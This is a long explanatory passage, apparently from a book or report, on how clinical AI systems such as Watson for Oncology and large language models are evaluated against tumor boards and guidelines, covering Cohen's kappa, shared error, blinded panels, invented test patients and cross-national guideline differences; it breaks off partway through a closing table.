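*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models the "correct" answer as the one most experts give, and each expert gives it with a certain probability. Researchers can learn something about this probability by asking several experts to judge each case separately. If it is 90 percent, a doctor is almost certain to give the correct answer in at least 80 of 100 cases. If it is 60 percent, the chance of doing so is about 1 in 60,000. At 50 percent, with two possible answers, the doctor does no better than chance. Low agreement with experts may therefore result from hard cases and be weak evidence about the skill of the person or system being compared.

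Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read. They used the majority's answer for each finding as the reference and scored three more radiologists and several AI models against it. The three additional radiologists matched the majority 95 percent of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63 percent when the five split three to two.

The pooled scores hid a large difference between the radiologists and the models. For an enlarged heart, Google's Gemini 3 was 0.02 behind the radiologists on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed findings and false alarms. On the unanimous cases, it was 0.35 behind. The divided cases lowered the radiologists' pooled score enough to make the two look nearly equal. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed, especially when overall performance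 is below 80 percent. Most of the strict concordance figures for Watson for Oncology are well below 80 percent.

A tumor board usually records one decision per patient, so its records don't show how divided the members were. Researchers could find out by asking members to write down their choices before the discussion. They would still be measuring consensus, and a unanimous board can be wrong.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

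Suppose doctors give regimen A to 70 of 100 patients and regimen B to the other 30. A program that recommends A to everyone has 70 percent concordance without using any patient records. If the doctors were right, following the program would give the wrong treatment to all 30 patients who needed B. In a hospital where the proportions were reversed, its concordance would drop to 30 percent.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two sides had made their choices independently, each using every option as often as it actually did:

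kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than expected by chance. The program always recommends A, and the doctors choose A for 70 percent of patients, so observed and expected agreement are both 70 percent and kappa is 0. Suppose a second program recommends A to 70 patients and B to 30, and also matches the doctors for 70 patients. Its expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. The two programs have the same concordance, but only the second has shown any ability to distinguish the patients for whom doctors choose A from those for whom they choose B.

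Kappa also has weaknesses, and the FDA discourages relying on any single measure of overall agreement. Its guidance describes two hypothetical tests that each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 people. Kappa is 0.78 for both, but one new test is negative for 19 of the 59 people who tested positive on the older one, while the other is negative for 1 of 41. Reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results would reveal the difference. For a treatment recommender, the equivalent is to report concordance for each treatment, including the rare ones.

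Agreement also depends on which patients are in the study. In another of the FDA's examples, the share of people with the condition falls from 23 to 7 percent, while both tests perform as before in people with the condition and in people without it. The new test's agreement with the older test's positive results drops from 90.9 to 76.8 percent. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the same level of agreement as another hospital reported, even if its doctors and the software behave the same way.

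### Shared error

Kappa counts agreement on the same mistake just as it counts agreement on the right answer. How much this matters depends on where the model's outputs and the clinicians' judgments came from.

If clinicians are right for 80 percent of patients, a system that copies them perfectly is also right for 80 percent. Its concordance with them is 100 percent, but when it agrees with them they are right 80 percent of the time, no more often than they would be without it.

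The second system makes its mistakes independently of the clinicians, and there are two treatments to choose from. The system and the clinicians are both right for 64 percent of patients and both wrong for 4 percent, so concordance is only 68 percent. But when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time (64 out of 68). Agreement with this system is therefore better evidence that a treatment is right than agreement with the first system, even though its concordance is lower.

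Very high concordance can be a sign that a system is repeating clinicians' mistakes. If the clinicians are right for 80 patients in 100, a flawless system that recommended one treatment per patient would agree with them on exactly those 80. A system that agreed with them on 93 must be repeating at least 13 of their mistakes.

Watson for Oncology was likely to share mistakes with the boards in these studies. Wu and colleagues describe its knowledge base as drawn mainly from NCCN guidelines and its New York trainers' expertise, and many of the boards, including Gil's, used the same guidelines. Where the guidelines are wrong, or wrong for Korean patients, Watson and the boards will tend to make the same mistake, and comparing their recommendations won't reveal it.

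In one of the studies that Oehring and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a model on a single board's past decisions about drugs for breast cancer. On one of two ways of counting the board's recommendations for chemotherapy, the model correctly identified 93 percent of the patients who got one and 89 percent of those who didn't. The corresponding figures were 55 and 78 percent for the European guideline, and 97 and 12 percent for the American guideline. The model is better than both guidelines at predicting what that board will do, but this doesn't show that its recommendations are better.

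Shared error is another reason to avoid the Manipal board's practice of reviewing only the disagreements. The FDA advised makers of diagnostic tests against this practice eleven years before the Manipal paper appeared. In the FDA's example of 220 people, settling only the disagreements raises apparent agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 percent, but the seven shared mistakes still count as correct. An outside panel that judges both recommendations blind is more likely to notice a shared mistake, unless its members learned from the same sources.

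### What agreement is good for

Concordance studies are still useful. If a system often gives advice that specialists reject, its developers need to know before any patient is treated, and running old cases through it is a cheap and harmless way to find out. Coiera accepts this use, calls concordance a measure of process, a step towards a result for the patient, and thinks it is at best a technical checkpoint before a major clinical trial. For this purpose the individual disagreements matter more than the percentage. A system with 95 percent concordance is unsafe if the other 5 percent includes a drug that could kill the patient.

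Whether high agreement is also a reason to *use* a system depends on what the hospital wants from it. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a task to someone or something else. In strategic delegation, the other party will do it better, as when we call a plumber. In economic delegation, the aim is to save time or money, as when people who could clean their own homes hire a cleaner.

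High concordance can support economic delegation, which requires only that the system be about as good as the experts. It can't by itself support strategic delegation, which requires a system better than the experts, because such a system must sometimes disagree with them to correct their mistakes. Di Nucci and colleagues suggest that the best available sign of superiority would be experts admitting, in a significant number of cases, that the system's advice should be followed after they have looked at its evidence.

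IBM made the economic argument in 2018, advertising that the system agreed with physicians in the vast majority of cases, "so experts can focus on what they do best". But a hospital saves specialists' time only if they stop doing some of the work. If the board still discusses every patient and checks every recommendation, as it must when the software only supports the decision, the system adds a task. Di Nucci and colleagues note that IBM's wording seems to imply handing over more than advice. They think that would require strategic rather than economic reasons, because the most important thing in choosing a cancer treatment is that the patient gets the best one. They do think the system could save time on more basic tasks, such as searching the literature.

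The Manipal paper proposed the most appealing use, which is in hospitals with few or no cancer specialists. Di Nucci and colleagues object that these hospitals want better decisions than their own doctors can make, so they need a strategic reason for using the system, and agreement with those doctors would be the wrong test.

The objection is sound but incomplete. Agreement with specialists elsewhere could be relevant, because a system that is no better than the experts who trained it can still be better than the person who uses it. Suppose that specialists are right for 80 percent of patients, a general doctor in a small hospital is right for 60 percent, and a system that names one treatment agrees with the specialists for 93 percent. The system must then be right for at least 73 percent, and the general doctor's patients would gain if the doctor followed it.

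The published results don't satisfy those conditions. The 93 percent describes a list of options, and a hospital without specialists lacks the skill to choose well from a list. For the green options alone, the first comparison gives 46 percent, which guarantees the right answer for only 26 percent of patients. A small hospital may also have no one like Manipal's oncology fellows to code the records. The argument also holds only if the small hospital has similar patients and can provide the same drugs.

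Coiera replied that the Manipal proposal lacked evidence. The study had no data on whether seeing the system's advice changes doctors' decisions, or whether the changed decisions help patients. Coiera wanted to know how often doctors change their minds when the system suggests something they hadn't considered, and how many cases it would have to process for one more patient to benefit, for example by surviving.

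## Blinded panels and invented test cases

Two methods judge a system's advice more directly than counting how often it matches clinicians' choices. In a blinded panel, experts rate the system's recommendation and the clinicians' choice without knowing which is which. In the other method, researchers invent patients and compare the system's advice for each with what a guideline recommends. A team in Bangkok tested Watson for Oncology with a blinded panel, while teams in Amsterdam and Copenhagen used invented patients.

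### The 1979 test of MYCIN

The Bangkok study is modelled on a test of MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to choose antibiotics. An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the specialists who rated the advice knew where it came from. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source from the raters in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

The MYCIN evaluation used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, at the stage when doctors must prescribe before the laboratory has identified the cause. The ten prescriptions for each case were MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, two junior doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote their own recommendation for each case and then rated the ten prescriptions,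 which were in random order and a standard format. Nobody had told them that one prescriber, MYCIN, was a computer program.

The raters accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5 percent of the Stanford specialists' and 30 percent of the student's. The student's low score suggests that the panel could tell good prescribing from bad. But no prescriber scored above 65 percent, mainly because the raters often disagreed with each other.

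Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, a test rarely available to cancer specialists. MYCIN's drugs would have worked in all ten cases, including three in which its recommendations lacked majority support from the panel. The raters may still have been right about those three, since a doctor who doesn't yet know the cause may reasonably want a second drug.

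### The Bangkok study

The Bangkok study, by Suwanvecho and colleagues, including MYCIN's creator Edward Shortliffe, covered patients with breast, colon, rectal or lung cancer whom Bumrungrad hospital had treated between January 2017 and July 2018. Research staff ran the cases through Watson for Oncology and paired the treatment each patient had received with a green (recommended) option. If the two were the same, the staff recorded a match and did not send the pair for review. Otherwise they hid the source of each option, shuffled the pairs, and gave them to a panel of the hospital's own oncologists, who agreed on a verdict.

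| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable, about equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, system's option preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, clinicians' choice preferred | 14 |
| Only the system's option unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the clinicians' choice unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

The system's option was unacceptable in 75 pairs (24 percent) and the clinicians' choice in 47 (15 percent). Both counts include the 28 pairs in which neither was acceptable. The abstract's figure of 70 percent for acceptable system options leaves out the 19 pairs in which only the clinicians' choice was unacceptable. Including them raises the system's figure to 76 percent, compared with 85 percent for the clinicians.

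The panel rejected only one of the two options in 66 pairs, and in 47 of those it rejected the system's, a split too uneven to attribute to chance. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes a "relatively equal number" of cases favoring each side. That is true only of the 32 pairs in which both options were acceptable and the panel preferred one. Most of the system's disadvantage came from lung and colon cancer, where the panel rejected only the system's option in 27 pairs and only the clinicians' in 4. For breast cancer, the counts were close, at 18 and 15.

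In one case from the panel's notes, the system recommended radiotherapy with cisplatin and etoposide for a 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer. The panel judged this chemotherapy too toxic at that age and accepted the hospital's combination of carboplatin and paclitaxel. In another case, the hospital's doctors had prescribed only a hormone-blocking drug for a patient with stage IIB breast cancer. The panel thought such a large tumor needed chemotherapy, so it sided with the system.

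The study counts all 166 identical pairs as acceptable, although the panel never reviewed them. The panel rejected the clinicians' choice in 47 of the 147 pairs it saw, so it would probably have rejected some of the shared choices too. If it had rejected a tenth of them, the acceptable share would have dropped to about 71 percent for the system and 80 percent for the clinicians. The gap would have stayed the same, since each rejection would count against both. The study is therefore better evidence of how the system compares with Bumrungrad's doctors than of how good either was.

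The choice of cases also helped the system. The researchers included only cases for which its options were available in Thailand, which removes problems with drug supply, one of the main reasons foreign advice fails. They also report leaving out pairs where the system gave several green options and none matched the clinicians' choice, because showing the panel the same case repeatedly might reveal the source. If one of several green options did match, they kept the case and counted it as identical, so agreement looks more common than it was.

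The panel defined "acceptable" as following Bumrungrad's practice. This definition favors the clinicians, who worked there, and weakens the blinding, because an oncologist who knows the hospital's usual drug combinations can often guess which option came from a colleague. The MYCIN study avoided this problem by using raters from other institutions.

Timing probably favored the system. The panel met in 2019 and applied that year's practice to decisions from 2017 and 2018. For one patient with rectal cancer, it rejected both options as out of date. For a patient with advanced lung cancer, it preferred the system's osimertinib to the hospital's older drug, gefitinib. If the staff ran the cases through the system in 2019, its advice may have reflected a year or two of evidence that the clinicians had not seen. The published counts are not enough to tell whether this outweighed the clinicians'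 home advantage.

IBM Watson Health paid for the study. The paper includes the counts that are unfavorable to the product, so the funding is less of a concern for the numbers than for the selection of cases and the wording of the conclusion.

### The Dutch study

A sample of real patients can easily miss a system's weak points, because most of the cases are common ones and doctors are more likely to want advice on unusual ones. Keikes and colleagues therefore invented their patients. They took the Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, in the decision-tree form used by Oncoguide, and listed every characteristic that could change its recommendation, such as stage, tumor grade and microsatellite status. They added serious kidney and liver disease, which Watson for Oncology took into account, and used ages of 45, 60 and 75. The resulting 190 patients covered every branch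 of the guideline.

The researchers entered each patient into the system and compared its advice with Oncoguide's. They gave a case a red flag if the system marked a chemotherapy green when the Dutch guideline did not support it for that patient, and an orange flag if the system marked such a chemotherapy amber. A case that qualified for both got only the red flag. They gave 69 cases (36 percent) a red flag, 96 (51 percent) an orange flag and 25 no flag. They found nothing to flag when they compared the same advice with the American NCCN guideline.

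One of the two patients whom Keikes and colleagues describe in full shows how this happens. The patient is 75, has serious kidney disease, and has had a stage II tumor removed. There was no sign of cancer in the lymph nodes, and the tumor is microsatellite stable. Its cells look highly abnormal under the microscope, which makes the patient high-risk under both guidelines.

| Treatment | Dutch guideline | American guideline, high-risk stage II | Watson for Oncology |
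|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorouracil without oxaliplatin | not recommended | listed as an option | recommended (red flag) |
| Capecitabine alone | not recommended | listed as an option | not recommended |
| FOLFOX | not recommended | listed as an option | not recommended |
| CAPOX | not recommended | listed as an option | not recommended |
| FLOX | not recommended | listed as an option | for consideration (orange flag) |
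| Surveillance | recommended | listed as an option | for consideration |

For high-risk patients with stable tumors, the Dutch guideline supports only chemotherapy combinations that include oxaliplatin. If a patient can't take oxaliplatin, presumably because of kidney disease in this case, the guideline advises no chemotherapy. The system recommended fluorouracil without oxaliplatin, which the American guideline also allows. A Dutch doctor who followed this advice would give an elderly patient chemotherapy that the national guideline advises against.

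The patient, the data entered and the system's answer are identical in both comparisons and only the guideline changes, so the difference between 165 flagged cases and none must come from the guidelines. With real patients, a disagreement could also arise because the patient refused treatment, the doctor had a personal preference, or someone coded the record wrongly.

The 36 percent is a share of invented patients, in which a rare combination of features counts as much as a common one, so a Dutch hospital can't use it to estimate how often it would get such advice. If the 165 flagged combinations described only a fifth of a hospital's colon cancer patients, the other four fifths would get advice with no flag.

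A flag also doesn't always mean that the patient should have gone without chemotherapy. The study had only 118 patients in stages I and II, so at least 47 of the 165 flagged cases were in stage III. The Dutch guideline normally recommends chemotherapy at that stage, so many of those flags probably concern the choice of drugs.

The lack of flags against the American guideline is not strong evidence that the system followed it closely. The researchers flagged only chemotherapy that a guideline did not support, and the American guideline supports a lot of it. For high-risk stage II patients, it lists five drug treatments as well as surveillance and clinical trials, so almost any advice would pass. The researchers also would not have flagged the system for rejecting a treatment that the guideline recommends.

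Keikes and colleagues did measure errors in both directions with a second score. For each of six treatments, a case gained up to two points for agreement and lost up to two for disagreement, for a total between −12 and +12. The median was +3 against the Dutch guideline and +5 against the American one, a much smaller difference than in the flags. But the total can hide a serious error. The 75-year-old with kidney disease scored +4 because the system and the Dutch guideline both rejected three of the treatments. The other patient described in the paper had no flag and also scored +4.

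For that 75-year-old, the system also rejected FOLFOX but suggested considering FLOX, which combines the same drugs on a different schedule. If kidney disease was the reason to avoid oxaliplatin in FOLFOX, it should also have been a reason to avoid it in FLOX. A clinician reading the list would have a good chance of noticing this. Neither guideline comparison would detect it, and both answers are acceptable under the American guideline.

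The researchers did not try to decide which guideline was better. They recommended that oncologists examine each disagreement, and that hospitals keep a set of test patients to rerun regularly, because users of a closed system can't otherwise tell when an update has changed its advice. Guidelines also change. In 2018, the Dutch association for medical oncology advised considering chemotherapy in stage II only for stable tumors that had grown right through the bowel wall. The 75-year-old's tumor had not, so by that standard even a patient with healthy kidneys would need only surveillance.

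### The Copenhagen pilot

In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried the system on 31 invented patients. Its advice matched the hospital's practice in about a third of the cases, was similar in another third, and was completely different in the rest. This is probably the Danish study for which STAT reported 33 percent agreement.

The Copenhagen Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017) gives a harsher account, in which at least a third of the suggested treatments were completely wrong. Leif Panduro Jensen, who headed the cancer department, said the system had recommended drugs that would have killed the patient. The hospital suspended its work with IBM, although Jensen remained convinced such systems would eventually be useful.

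The doctors mostly blamed the system's American origins. One told an interviewer that the system had not been adapted to local conditions, and that American specialists rely on studies that Europeans would discard. The Danish doctors trusted Nordic research more, which can use registries covering the whole population. Jensen's department proposed giving the system continuous access to the newest European methods and then repeating the test, but Jensen said this did not seem to fit IBM's development plans.

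The Dutch results make this explanation plausible for many of the disagreements, but the pilot can't confirm it. The doctors could have tested it by comparing the 31 answers with the American guideline, as the Dutch team did. Answers that followed the guideline would have pointed to a difference between countries, and the rest would have been errors by American standards too.

National differences can't easily explain the potentially fatal recommendation. Jensen said these were drugs that the patient "should never be given again", which suggests that the danger came from something in the patient's treatment history. No national guideline would endorse giving them in that case. Either the system failed to use the history or nobody had entered it. The Danish team supplied 17 pieces of information per patient, and if these didn't include an earlier reaction, the system could not have taken it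 into account.

The pilot is weaker evidence than the other two studies. The doctors knew which advice was the system's and compared it with their own practice, so "completely different" and "completely wrong" may describe the same cases. The figure of a third is also imprecise because there were only 31 cases. Even if they had been a random sample of patients, the true rate could have been between about a fifth and a half.

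This uncertainty mattered less for the hospital's own decision, because one recommendation that could kill a patient is a good reason to stop and investigate, whatever the overall rate. Invented patients are well suited to finding such errors, since nobody gets hurt and researchers can include as many unusual cases as they like. To learn how often real patients would get worse advice than they get now, a hospital would need something like the Bangkok design, preferably with an outside panel and the identical pairs included. None of the three studies tracked patients' outcomes.

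### The same methods applied to language models

The Dutch team had to enter every case by hand, which limited how many they could test. Language models can now write test cases. *MedGUIDE* (2025) listed every path through NCCN decision trees, used models to write a patient case to fit each path, and turned these into 16,000 multiple-choice questions about which treatment came next. Because all the answers come from American guidelines, a high score would not show that a model's advice is suitable outside the United States.

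*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, comes closest to the Dutch comparison of two guidelines. It used BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work with separate US and International editions. A language model compared the editions and picked out differences in, for example, first-choice drugs, dose limits and when to operate. It then wrote 731 patient cases, one for each difference, with a set of correct answers from each edition. Google's Gemini models did worse on the International versions than on the US ones. Web search narrowed the gap by 4.2 percentage points, but the models still did much worse with it than when the researchers gave them the relevant guideline.

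The two editions differ on all of these patients, so the gap would be smaller among ordinary patients. The International edition also combines guidelines from several regions, including the United States, so a good score on it wouldn't show that the advice fits Thai or Danish practice. Another weakness is that Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, although Bergamaschi and colleagues calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings.

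Language models may also recognize a clinical guideline recommendation but fail to follow it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, on conversations built around 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. The models recognized 71 to 90 percent of the recommendations when they appeared in a conversation, but followed only 22 to 63 percent when giving the advice themselves.

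The best model could name the guideline behind a recommendation only 30 percent of the time. A doctor outside the United States who doesn't know which country's guideline the advice follows will find it hard to check whether it applies. Today's leading models are much more capable than the ones in this test, so they would probably score higher.

As with Watson for Oncology, the results depend heavily on the reference standard. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,586 decisions from NCCN guidelines and 419 published cases of colorectal cancer. For 35.7 percent of the guideline questions and 66.4 percent of the published cases, none of the models gave the correct answer.

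For the published cases, the "correct" answer was the treatment the patient had received. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could follow the guideline perfectly and still be marked wrong. The guideline questions have a milder version of this problem, because in 920 of them the guideline permits two or more treatments and the model has to pick the one that best fits the patient. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable treatments.

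Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, and this breakdown is more useful to a hospital than the overall score. Some questions left out a fact needed for the decision, such as a mutation test, and the right response was to ask for it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments, such as choosing a treatment without the missing fact, three to five times as often as the other seven models, and they did not score higher overall.

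The direction of the errors can also be informative. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Birsin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with a tumor board on 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, the same stage as most of the Dutch test patients. ChatGPT and the board recommended the same type of treatment for 70.4 percent of patients, and for 91.1 percent they agreed on whether to give chemotherapy at all. When they disagreed, ChatGPT mostly recommended stronger treatment, much as Watson for Oncology had in Amsterdam. The cause could be American guidelines in ChatGPT's training data or a general tendency to recommend more treatment. Scoring the same answers against two national guidelines would help distinguish these explanations.

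All the tests built on guidelines depend on the guideline being right for the patient. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, objects that guidelines go out of date and set general professional standards, which may not lead to the best treatment for a particular person. Its example is a patient in a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for doctors, followed the guidelines and recommended increasing the patient's dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, when the dose should have gone down. A test that scored only agreement with the guideline could have marked this answer correct.

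Experts who read the whole case are more likely to catch such a mistake. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), researchers collected 237 treatment plans for 79 patients, some written by two language models and the rest by the patients' oncologists. Five oncologists at UF Health in Florida scored the plans from 1 to 5 on correctness, safety and three other qualities, without knowing who or what wrote them. They scored each plan individually, so even a plan identical to the oncologists' own was reviewed, unlike the matching pairs in Bangkok. But all five raters came from one health system, so they could miss a mistake that its doctors share.

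## Why advice based on one country's guidelines fails in another

In *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches*, Liang, Li and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that compared Watson for Oncology with local doctors in eight Chinese provinces. Nine of the studies gave reasons for the disagreements. Seven of those nine mentioned drugs that were unavailable or that doctors used outside their approved purpose, three mentioned differences in treatment protocols, and two mentioned cost, logistics or preference.

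These are counts of studies, so a cause that affected one patient counts as much as one that affected fifty. The reasons also came largely from the doctors whose choices were in question, and doctors explaining a disagreement are more likely to name a missing drug than their own mistake. Some of the reviewers worked for IBM, which could promise to add a missing drug by customizing the product. The individual studies give a better idea of how much each cause matters.

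### Guidelines that draw different lines

Bergamaschi and colleagues give an example from outside cancer care: a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5 percent ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. British guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk reaches 10 percent.

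Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. Of 1,000 women like her, about 45 would have one within ten years without the drug. Taking it would spare about 11 women, and the other 989 would take it for a decade without that benefit. Doctors in both countries can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether treatment is worthwhile. A system that recommends the statin to a doctor in London contradicts the guidance that the doctor works under, even though it has made no factual error.

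Disagreements about cancer treatment are usually harder to interpret. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. The tumor board chose a green option for 27 of them (41.5 percent) and a green or amber one for 57 (87.7 percent). The researchers then sorted the 38 patients for whom the board did not choose a green option:

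| Reason for the disagreement | Patients |
|---|---|
| After surgery, the board chose the drug S-1 alone and the system chemotherapy with radiotherapy | 13 |
| After surgery, the board chose S-1 alone and the system a two-drug combination | 6 |
| Metastatic cancer with the HER2 protein: different drug combinations | 11 |
| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| The patient refused a drug that insurance did not cover | 3 |
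| The system did not take account of the patient's medical history | 2 |

Half of the disagreements concern S-1, a chemotherapy drug that Korean doctors commonly give after surgery has removed the whole tumor. American doctors more often add radiotherapy. The study has no data comparing survival under the two approaches, so it can't show whether the Korean board or the New York specialists had the better plan.

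The strict figure also overstates the disagreement. The system listed the board's choice as amber for 30 of the 38 patients, so S-1 must have been an amber option for at least 11 of the 19 who received it. For most patients, the system and the board differed over which of several acceptable treatments to put first. The HER2 row is less reliable than the others because the paper elsewhere reports only nine HER2-positive patients in the whole sample.

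Doctors can also disagree about the order of surgery and chemotherapy. In Qingdao, 11 patients with stage IV stomach cancer had surgery after drug treatment, whereas the system advised continuing drugs or radiotherapy until the cancer progressed. Tian and colleagues believe that surgery improves the prognosis of patients whose tumors have shrunk, and cite supporting research. But such patients would probably live longer than others even without surgery, so only a comparison with similar patients who kept taking drugs could show whether surgery helps.

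National practice doesn't fully explain differences in concordance. *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* covers 322 patients with stomach cancer in Daegu, also in South Korea. Broad concordance was 87 percent, almost the same as at Gil, but strict concordance was 73 percent. The Daegu team excluded patients who had chemotherapy before surgery and included those who needed only check-ups afterwards. These choices probably removed some of the cases on which Korean and American doctors differ most.

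### Drugs that patients can't get

*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the system's options with the treatment given to 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing. The hospital's treatment matched a green or amber option for 121 patients (73.3 percent). Of the other 44, 18 had received icotinib and 10 nedaplatin. Chinese regulators had approved both drugs, but American regulators had not, and the system did not offer them.

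The system's list includes a similar drug for each. Icotinib blocks EGFR, a protein that drives some lung cancers, as gefitinib does, and nedaplatin is a derivative of cisplatin. Counting these pairs as matches raises concordance to 90.3 percent. The researchers cite studies in which icotinib worked as well as similar drugs and nedaplatin had fewer toxic effects than cisplatin. If those studies are right, the disagreement left the 28 patients no worse off.

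Wu and colleagues describe a Chinese study of 102 women with metastatic breast cancer in which the system and the tumor board disagreed on treatment for 74 of them. About 30 of these disagreements arose because China had not yet approved CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells. The board may have chosen the best treatment it could provide, but a patient in New York could have had a better one.

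An approved treatment may still be impractical if nobody will pay for it. At Gil, the system suggested paclitaxel, irinotecan, or docetaxel with carboplatin for a 72-year-old man with heart disease and recurrent stomach cancer. Korea's national insurance did not cover them for him. McNamara and colleagues mention a Chinese review in which economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement, though agreement was still fairly high, at 79 percent for breast cancer and 97 percent for lung cancer.

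### Differences in disease and in patients

Mutations in the EGFR gene make some lung cancers respond to drugs such as gefitinib. Liu and colleagues, in a study from Changsha in Hunan province, put the mutation rate at about 15 percent in Europe and America and 50 percent or more in China. In the Beijing study, 26 percent of patients had a mutation.

Once a doctor has entered a patient's test result, how common the mutation is among other patients makes no difference to a treatment recommender. In Hunan, having a mutation had no measurable effect on agreement between the system and clinicians, but only eight patients had a known mutation.

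The mutation rate matters more for patients without a test result, who made up 65 percent of the Hunan sample. If doctors gave ordinary chemotherapy to 100 untested patients, they would miss about 15 candidates for a targeted drug in Europe and 50 or more in China, according to Liu and colleagues' figures. The mutation rate also affects how many patients the system can advise. It gave no advice for 33 Hunan patients, 14 of whom had cancer that had progressed after targeted therapy. Such patients will be more common where the mutation is more common.

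Drug response can differ between populations too. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) discusses clopidogrel, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes. One gene variant makes the drug less effective. Between 10 and 20 percent of people of European descent carry the variant, compared with 23 to 45 percent of people of East Asian descent and 40 to 77 percent of Pacific Islanders. About 95 percent of the participants in the early trials were of European descent, so a system trained on those results would overestimate the drug's effectiveness in the other groups.

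In Hunan, 34 of the 51 disagreements were about the timing of chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The system recommended giving them together, while the hospital gave one after the other. Liu and colleagues explain that Chinese patients usually have a weaker physique and often can't tolerate both at once, and Yao and colleagues give a similar reason.

Neither paper includes data on side effects to support this explanation. The Hunan abstract describes the outcomes of the local treatments as excellent, but the paper doesn't report any outcomes. The explanation may be correct, but the hospital may also have been less able to manage the side effects of combined treatment, or its doctors may have been following habit.

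### Age, other illnesses and patients' wishes

One Hunan patient had stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The system recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In Beijing, doctors gave nine patients one chemotherapy drug where the system recommended two. Some of these patients were about 80 years old and still active enough to qualify for the second, platinum-based drug, but their doctors thought it would be too toxic.

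Agreement between the AI and clinicians is often lower for older patients. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy*, a study of 1,301 patients in Nanjing, reports on 1,121 women with chemotherapy decisions after surgery. Broad concordance was 70 percent for women aged 40 or younger and 44 percent for those over 70. Wu and colleagues also cite a Chinese study of cervical cancer in which agreement was lower for patients registered in rural areas, where cost and travel may have influenced the choice of treatment.

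Most of these disagreements have little to do with the system's country of origin. A doctor in New York would also treat the tuberculosis first. National differences can't explain why Dutch boards sometimes depart from the advice of Oncoguide, a Dutch program. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, the boards' decisions did not even partly match its advice for about 6 percent of breast and colorectal cancer patients and 12 percent of prostate cancer patients. The reasons included clinical trials, other illnesses and unusual features of the tumor. We should therefore expect some disagreement of this kind even with a system that follows local guidelines perfectly.

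### Advice that has gone out of date

Wu and colleagues report that, in a Korean study of 656 patients with colorectal cancer, agreement between the system and doctors on metastatic disease fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent after a change in insurance. Korean insurance had begun to pay for biologic drugs, which target particular molecules. Doctors started to prescribe them, while the system kept recommending older chemotherapy. The patients' disease had not changed, and the medical evidence may not have either. A hospital that relied on the earlier agreement figure would have badly misjudged the system's performance a few years later.

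In Nanjing, the system often recommended CMF, a three-drug combination that the hospital had not used for years. Doctors first reported results for CMF in 1976. The hospital's researchers cite a pooled analysis in which another combination, FEC, reduced breast cancer deaths by about 22 percent compared with CMF, but the system never recommended FEC. Its advice looks dated by international standards, although the researchers also cite trials in which CMF did about as well as a two-drug combination that the hospital used.

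The Beijing study had the opposite problem, as did the Manipal study. Yao and colleagues used a 2019 version of the system to judge treatments from 2014 to 2018, and the hospital's choice was a green option for only 5 of the 165 patients. The system ranked immunotherapy first for many patients, and osimertinib, a newer EGFR drug, first for those with an EGFR mutation. Chinese doctors couldn't yet prescribe most of these drugs for such patients.

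### Errors, local choices and worse local care

A disagreement can mean that the system made an error, that local doctors made a reasonable choice, or that local patients were getting worse care than they could have had elsewhere. The Nanjing researchers acknowledge that their study can't show who was right. For some of the disagreements described above, though, one reading is more plausible than the others:

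| Disagreement | Most plausible reading | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment despite active tuberculosis | Error by the system | The advice would be dangerous in any country |
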